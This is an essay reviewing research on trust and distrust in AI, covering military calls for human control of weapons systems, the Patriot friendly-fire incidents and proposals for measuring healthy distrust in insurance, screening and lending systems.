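Military organisations have long tried to reassure the public by promising "meaningful human control" of AI. *Trust in AI* (Balis and O’Neill, 2022), a paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, argues that this is "no longer an adequate response" because AI is becoming too widespread and too fast. Missile and cyber defences already have to react faster than people can. AI also selects and interprets the information that commanders see, so a person can make the final decision and still have little control over it.

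They propose five "trust points" instead: the purpose of the AI, its data, its processing, its outputs, and the organisation around it. They treat these as multiplicative, so a complete lack of trust in one reduces overall trust to zero. This is a useful reminder that good software cannot make up for bad data, but it is less useful as a measure, because people can have high trust at all five points and be wrong.

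The history of the Patriot air-defence system supports part of Balis and O'Neill's argument. According to them, the military put people back into part of the decision process after a Patriot hit a British Tornado, and a Patriot then shot down another friendly aircraft anyway. But Razin and Alexander found that the operators could have stopped both attacks and had learned in training to trust the system. This suggests that human control failed partly because nobody had made sure operators would use it, which is a reason to test it before giving up on it.

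An army could test whether human control is "meaningful" by planting false targets in exercises and counting how many the operators reject in the time available. This would give the word a definition that a legislator could check. Exercises only approximate war, as Balis and O'Neill acknowledge, and real combat provides too few cases to fill the gap. Where no person can react in time, the test would at least show that a promise of human control is false. The important decision would then be the earlier one about where and when to switch the system on.

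Balis and O'Neill want to help the armed forces adopt AI effectively, and they build on a report by QinetiQ, which sells defence technology. They set legal and ethical questions aside, so their argument cannot settle whether a person should be held accountable for a killing. Such accountability is one of the main reasons people ask for human control.

Their best example of building trust comes from the French army, whose parachute regiments lost confidence when machines were introduced to pack parachutes. The army restored it by making the machine's supervisor jump with a randomly chosen parachute. Not knowing which parachute would be chosen gave the supervisor an excellent reason to check them all, and the soldiers could see this without understanding the machine. This incentive mattered more than the result of any single jump, which would usually be safe even if one parachute in 100 were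 faulty.

### Healthy distrust and its costs

Measures like these assume that some distrust is useful. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues, 2025) defines healthy distrust as a justified, careful stance towards certain ways of using AI. The paper's example is a health insurer that uses AI to predict customers' illnesses and raise their premiums. Even if independent agencies have certified the system, customers still have good reason to distrust it, because the insurer profits if the system overestimates their risk, and better software can't remove that conflict of interest.

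In *The Importance of Distrust in AI*, Peters and Visser (2023) similarly argue that preventing overreliance requires operators to be able to spot reasons not to rely on a particular output. They draw on research that treats trust and distrust as separate dimensions, so a person can have a lot of both. For example, a radiologist might trust an AI to find common tumours but distrust it on unusual scans. Lowering the radiologist's overall trust would waste the AI's help with the common tumours.

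Distrust does harm when people can't tell whether the AI is right. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, for example, AI sceptics rejected more correct figures. An overseer who blocked AI-supported breast screening out of general suspicion would probably delay the detection of some women's cancers.

*Humble Machines* (Knowles, Richards and colleagues, 2022) also discusses the harm done by misplaced distrust, but mostly covers cases where an organisation's AI wrongly marks honest people as untrustworthy. A lender loses money on a bad loan, while a wrongful refusal mostly harms the applicant, so the lender has a reason to set a strict threshold. If it counts a bad loan as nine times worse than a wrongful refusal, it will reject anyone with less than a 90 per cent chance of repaying. Given 100 applicants who each have an 85 per cent chance, it would reject them all, including about 85 who would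 have repaid.

Such mistakes can also go unnoticed, because an agency that expects widespread fraud may take a large number of accusations as proof that its system works. Knowles and colleagues argue that people who have been through this become resentful and demoralised, and reasonably distrust the next system too. They do not test this theory, but the Post Office's treatment of subpostmasters fits it well.

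The two accounts agree that much public distrust is justified, and neither recommends talking people out of it. They differ on the remedy. Knowles and colleagues hope to restore trust with systems that give proper weight to the harm of wrongly distrusting someone. Paaßen and colleagues' insurer example shows the limit of this approach, because a company that chooses a generous threshold today can tighten it next year without telling anyone. Customers would need a regulator to check the threshold, or a published count of the people the system wrongly penalised.

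Calling distrust "healthy" means more when the distrustful person can name the evidence that would change their mind. Otherwise, writers can easily use the word for any distrust they share. A claimant might ask how many wrongful refusals an agency has reversed, and a legislator might ask what share of planted errors its operators catch. The agency can provide both figures. If the figures are good and the distrust doesn't change, it is either misplaced or about something other than errors, such as whether the agency should be making these predictions at all.
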